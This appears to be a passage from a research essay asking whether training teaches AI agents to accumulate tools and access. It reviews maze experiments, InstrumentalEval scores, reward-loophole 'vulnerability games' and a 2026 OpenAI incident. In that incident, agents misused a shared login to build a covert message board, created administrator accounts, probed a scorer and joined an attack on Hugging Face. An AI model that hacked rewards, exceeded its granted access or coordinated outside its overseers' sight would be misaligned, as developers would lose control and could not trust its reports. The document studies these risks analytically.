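A black cross starts the second stage worth 1, because the agent already values crosses. That leaves only 1 point to learn, so black gains 0.5, half what it would gain in an untrained agent. Red keeps its value of 1. The agent would then choose a red diamond over a black one, although the second stage rewarded it only for a black object.

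In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order had a small but real effect.

By analogy, short tasks that neither reward nor penalise extra access might leave an earlier preference for it in place. To be confident of removing that preference, developers would have to penalise extra access in the later stage, or forbid it and check that agents comply. But the analogy is loose. Reaching an object in the mazes finished the episode, so the objects were ends in themselves, and no agent had to collect one thing to get another. Brown and Young measured actions, but every episode took place in a new maze, so nothing persisted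 except what the network had learned. They also trained only one agent for each combination of goals, and all the agents had the same kind of image-processing network.

Which features of a goal an agent will learn is also hard to predict. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An agent that learns to request tokens could similarly come to favour the request form, tokens in general, or anything that widens its access.

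### Written answers from a language model

Unlike these maze agents, language models can read that a task is the last one or that a token is off limits. They can also describe plans they have no means of carrying out, and some research measures these descriptions. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues built a test called InstrumentalEval to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model writes an answer, and a second model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour.

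Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the test on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers had released from different points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce answers like those preferred in comparisons. Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards from programs that checked the model's answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o was the main judge in the test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as a check.

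| Version | Answers flagged, out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% | 88.2% |

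Alparslan and colleagues conclude that instrumental behaviour rises during preference training and early reinforcement learning and then falls. The fall is fairly well supported. Of the 19 scenarios flagged after imitation, 13 were no longer flagged at the end, and only three others had been added. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

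The evidence that reinforcement learning caused any of the rise is much weaker. The rate had already reached 38.2% before reinforcement learning began. The six versions from the first 200 steps average 38.6%, and those just before and after the peak scored 34.2% and 38.2%. The 46.1% peak may just be one high reading on a plateau. The two judges also disagreed most at that point, so the answers there were hard to classify.

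The test measures only statements, since the model has no tools, workspace or later task and so can't gather anything. Some prompts also invite bad answers. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks it to include any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that describes such steps may only be following the prompt. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and two other features of the prompts explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and that removing a simple measure of harmful wording left the fall unchanged. They could not rule out more complicated effects.

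A lower final score could mean that the model is less inclined to seek power, or that it has become less likely to write about it. Alparslan and colleagues raise this problem for the category of appearing aligned, where a model with something to hide would also score well. They also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, so a version that reasoned for longer might score lower because it reached the limit before it proposed anything.

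Even if the fall is entirely real, it is little evidence about the effects of training on task chains. Training a model on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, doesn't reward acquiring access, because access wouldn't help the model answer correctly. The result does count against the simpler claim that reinforcement learning of any kind makes a language model talk more like a power-seeker.

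### Exploits that carry over

Other experiments reward a language model for a behaviour, then check whether that behaviour appears elsewhere. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers trained models on four "vulnerability games". Each game has a task and a loophole that raises the reward, and nobody tells the model to use the loophole.

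According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account by the organisation behind much of the work, the loopholes were these:

- The style of a prompt gave away whether the model was in a test or in ordinary use, so it could refuse harmful requests only when it seemed to be in a test.
- The model reported whether its own answers were correct, and audits were rare, so it could claim success every time.
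- A summary earned reward for sharing words with a reference text, whether or not it was any good.
- The model submitted its code in a file that also had a field for the score, so it could fill in the score itself.

Models often learned to use these loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. In some games they found the exploit by chance, and the reward then made it more common. The paper reports that exploits could transfer in "structured but limited ways". IBM Research adds that a model that had learned one exploit could be quicker to discover another. It also describes the exploits as "broadly translatable and generalizable", but the paper's narrower description is safer to rely on.

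The limited transfer suggests that the models learned something between a habit tied to one game, which would not have transferred at all, and a general aim of maximising reward by any means, which should have transferred more widely. They may have learned several related tricks, or an ability to find loopholes only when these resemble the old ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found stronger transfer for models trained on loopholes in historical regulations. The best of these models later found more of the loopholes planted in invented rules than models trained directly on those rules.

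These games test something closer to action than InstrumentalEval does, especially the one in which the model changes its own score. But each game consists of separate submissions, with no persistent workspace where a model could store anything for the next one. The games also test cheating rather than gathering tools and access, and an agent could learn either without the other. Several exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model, a finding more relevant to accumulation. If the same is true of gathering tools, an agent that learned it from reward might keep doing it after later training that would remove an imitated habit.

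### The case for a general appetite

Alec Harris argues in *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, that long tasks will eventually produce agents that seek power much more strongly than present models do. Reinforcement learning credits an action with everything it contributes to the final reward, directly or indirectly. But training a language model to predict text treats the earlier words as fixed, so the model gains nothing by writing something that would make later words easier to predict. Similarly, an agent rewarded separately for each task gets no credit for writing a script that helps with a later one.

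In longer tasks, more of an action's value comes from its later effects. Alec Harris expects that if the tasks also require general problem-solving, a model will apply the same results-driven approach everywhere. That approach favours gaining power, because power helps with most aims. The early signs may look harmless. For example, an agent might start a task by logging in to whatever servers it might need.

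The experiments with mazes and task chains strengthen this argument in some ways. When tasks vary, cross-task credit may reinforce getting access more consistently than it reinforces building any one tool. The agent with the keys also suggests that learning to gather is easier than learning when to stop. Training may rarely give an agent more than it needs, and later stages may not remove a preference for gathering that it has already learned. Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown adds a theoretical reason for concern, if their assumptions hold.

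But the agent Alec Harris describes is a consequentialist, which chooses actions for their results. It has the skill of investing over a long planning horizon, rather than the goal of having tools and access. It should stop gathering them when no future result matters to it, and it would gather forbidden access only if it gave the prohibition too little weight. Training also doesn't always push an agent to gather more. After training, SAGE's agent wrote fewer functions than the original model and used more of them.

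The post itself describes a buffer, in that imitation comes before reinforcement learning and seems to shape a model more strongly, and a decent character hardly hurts performance when the task is a mathematics problem. Alec Harris expects developers to train past this buffer because agents that pursue results are useful for making money or speeding up AI research, and because a developer that holds back may lose its lead to one that doesn't. The experiments can't test this part of the argument because it is a forecast about competition between companies.

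### The case for behaviour bound to its setting

Unlike the agent in the maze, which couldn't be told that half the keys were useless, a language model can be given instructions. It reads them throughout a task, so "work only in this folder" can change what it does next without new training. On this view, an agent mostly does what its setting and instructions call for, and training on task chains changes what it does in settings like those chains.

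The experiments on reusable tools fit this view well. SAGE's agents wrote functions because they were prompted to and because they imitated examples of it. LaMer's agents did better on kinds of household chores they had not trained on, but those chores took place in the same simulated homes. The vulnerability games produced limited transfer. OLMo-3 wrote fewer power-seeking answers after a long period of reinforcement learning. Even the agents that hoarded keys stopped once enough training mazes contained surplus keys.

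Behaviour that depends on the setting can still be unsafe. A habit appears wherever the setting resembles training, and developers try to make training resemble real work, so the agent would request the token in the repositories where companies use the agent. Reward can also conflict with instructions. Unless the score penalises taking a forbidden credential, training can gradually weaken the responsiveness to instructions that this view relies on.

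The vulnerability game about prompt style raises a further problem. A model that behaves differently when a task looks like a test could pass all five tests and still take the token later. Researchers would have to make the tests look like ordinary work. They would announce the last task in the middle of a message about something else, as a busy colleague might, and leave the forbidden token in an old configuration file rather than in a folder marked off limits.

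None of these experiments gives a language-model agent a persistent workspace and then removes its reason or permission to gather more tools or access. The closest thing to such a test may be an unplanned workspace that agents at OpenAI came to share between May and July 2026.

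## An unplanned shared workspace at OpenAI, May to July 2026

The workspace was a package repository, a service that stores software for other machines to install. OpenAI ran its agents in separate containers and meant most of them to have no contact with each other. But many containers installed software from the same repository, and OpenAI had given them a shared login to it, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026). Resetting a container did not change the repository, so whatever one agent wrote there was still available to agents in later runs.

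### From a stray file to a message board

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach. While looking for a way to get them, it accidentally wrote a file to the repository. OpenAI's table of events lists an earlier stray file, from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added requests and replies.

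The agents didn't have to break into anything to pass messages, because the shared login let them write to the repository. But OpenAI had granted the login for installing software, so using it for messages is like keeping the test database's password for tasks it wasn't meant for.

Agents also accumulated access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the repository and created two administrator accounts. Agents kept control of it until 4 July, when their heavy use made it fail. OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July and started an empty replacement the next day. It also stopped giving new runs the shared login. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents had a new message board.

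The agents that started it came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed and never intended to release. The replacement repository contained none of the old notes, but the model still had whatever habits it had learned during training.

### What agents left for each other

The fullest account of the second board is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw to obtain secret data. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and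 datasets. Of 100 whose motives an AI classifier labelled, 97 wanted information about the test's scorer and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

The table follows some of what agents left from one user to the next.

| What agents left | Who used it later |
|---|---|
| A request for a missing file, 12 May | Agents that found such notes from 13 May and added their own |
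| Findings and unfinished projects, 9 July | A new agent with the same task and a larger budget |
| A mailbox for messages to one agent, 10 July | An agent that copied the idea within minutes |
| A way of signing messages, 13 July | A later wave of agents that rediscovered the board |
| Material for gaining administrator access, before 19 July | Agents of a different OpenAI model |

The handover on 9 July had the largest effect. The agent that had started the main board learned that a newcomer had the same task and much more budget left, so it sent the newcomer its notes. The newcomer became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

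Agents also built and maintained tools for others, including software that made it easier to reach the internet and an automated log of container resets. Some agents seem to have saved copies of their notes on the board so that a reset would not erase them. METR identified 5,855 shared files but ran or read only a small part of them, so it is hard to say how many were useful tools.

The first mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the board's main list had become too long, the same kind of clutter that made large skill libraries harder to use. A third agent created a mailbox about eight hours after that, and it was the first that METR could show another agent had deliberately copied. The copy eventually held 124 entries.

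Agents at OpenAI reused accounts and permissions, while the task chains in persistent workspaces offered no evidence on whether agents do this. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. During its cleanup the next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

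The first premise therefore held here, although nobody had planned it. The incident also gives some support to the fourth, that varied tasks favour general means. Agents with many different tasks worked together on methods that would help all of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought access, information and credentials that might help the group. But the tasks all came from one test with one scorer, so they varied much less than the jobs an agent might meet in ordinary use.

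### Help that put the helper's task at risk

Many agents believed, often correctly, that their task was impossible, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Some of their experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. For example, one agent volunteered to crash its own container to see whether it would restart. Its record ends right after the attempt, and other agents soon posted warnings not to repeat it.

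Many volunteers had little to lose. The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit others that were nearly out of budget, and several volunteers thought the scorer would reject their work whatever they did. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. The cost $c$ of helping in the break-even rule was then close to zero, so even a small benefit to the group justified helping.

An agent with more to lose made the opposite choice, dropping its planned experiment minutes before submitting it. It had estimated that the experiment would improve its chances by less than 5% and might carry a risk above 20% of spoiling its own task. But how much an agent had to lose doesn't explain every case. One volunteer had a very large budget left and worried about giving it up, until other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

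An agent that wants reward only for its own task has no reason to help other runs in this way. For many of these agents, the end of the run was also a natural last-task test, and some still prepared things that only others could use. They may have wanted other copies of the model to do well. They may also have cooperated out of habit, since OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. METR adds that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

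None of this work improved their scores. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they didn't rely on it because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The second premise, that building is worthwhile over the sequence, was therefore false for much of what they built. They built it anyway because agents act on how useful they expect a tool to be, and these agents were badly wrong about that.

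### Did the first board teach agents to build the second?

The first evidence for a training effect is the order of events. The model trained while the first board existed, OpenAI erased the board, and agents running the model made another. The new board appeared about 19 hours after the earliest runs that METR examined. In May, according to the timeline Willison (2026) compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, the first note came five days after OpenAI began a training run for an unreleased model. The shorter delay could be a sign of learning, but OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents in July, many with tasks they couldn't complete, and a single agent can start a board.

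OpenAI gives its own explanation in the alignment section of its technical report. In rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to communicate when the official tool was switched off. OpenAI believes they were generalising from training with that tool, in which collaboration helped. Training then reinforced the improvised communication, which probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the later tests.

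Agents wrote many of the early notes as memory for their own use or to test how a system worked, rather than to help with other agents' tasks. Other agents then found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. A shared workspace can therefore begin to accumulate things as a by-product of ordinary work, before any agent has learned to build for later runs.

OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. If reward had only taught agents to leave more notes, the overall rate would probably have risen too. The increase in serious cases is consistent with an effect of training, but the board was also filling up over the same weeks, so agents later in training had more to find and pass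 on.

It is also unclear which actions training would have reinforced. If training scored each run separately, it would have favoured asking for files over supplying them, just as per-task reward favours using tools over making them. OpenAI doesn't report whether attempts that used the board scored higher than the others in their group, and the third premise depends on that comparison.

Several other features of the case could have produced a second board even if the model had never encountered the first:

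- OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.
- Many tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.
- Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, so the amount of time they had to look around mattered.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, also used the board. METR searched for users of the main board and found 1,196 records, of which Sol accounts for 122 and the research model for the other 1,074. OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol had any contact with the first board during training, so Sol can't serve as a control.

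Judging by its reasoning, the agent that started the main board doesn't seem to have been acting out of habit. While looking for something else, it discovered that it could write to the repository. About seven hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible, it realised that it could leave messages there and called this "interesting". However, an agent's stated reasoning may not show why an idea occurred to it, and training could have made this one easier to think of.

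The outside investigators at METR can't settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and how the behaviour arose there. They also left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, since most of the roughly 1,300 records were extremely long, and they warn that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

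The case is strong evidence for one part of the fifth premise, since agents often recognised that what they were doing was outside their task and most continued, though some refused to take part. It is weak evidence that the behaviour carries over to different settings, because the tests ran on the same kind of infrastructure as the training. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI calls such experiments preliminary, and they didn't measure whether agents still left notes for each other, but they suggest that much of the behaviour depended on its setting.

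### What later experiments add

Researchers have since tried to recreate parts of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), groups of 70 agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, or 100 running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, worked in an environment whose configuration listed a shared message board. Nobody assigned the board to them, but that one line was enough for them to start coordinating on it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents coordinated through storage that all of them could write to, although nobody asked them to collaborate or even told them that the storage was shared. An independent replication found the same.

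Models from other developers had presumably never trained with OpenAI's first board, so an agent doesn't need that experience to use a shared channel. The experience could still make agents quicker to look for one or better at using it. OpenAI's agents also had to work out for themselves in July that a package repository could serve as a board, a step that listing a board in a configuration file removes.

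*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) tested single agents in imitation environments, with software simulating the other agents. How often an agent contacted the others depended strongly on the notes it found in the repository. The researchers don't know what notes the real agents saw and consider this the most likely flaw in their reconstruction. The result supports the idea that a workspace's contents can lead agents to add to it, whatever their training, but it can't explain why an agent would leave the first note in an empty repository.

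To isolate the effect of training, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks and an empty repository to two versions of the research model, one saved before the first board appeared and one from the end of training. The two versions would also differ in everything else the model learned in between, so a better comparison would add a third version trained with no shared place to write. OpenAI shut the model down on 25 July and put its saved versions in restricted storage. METR had no access to the model during the investigation.
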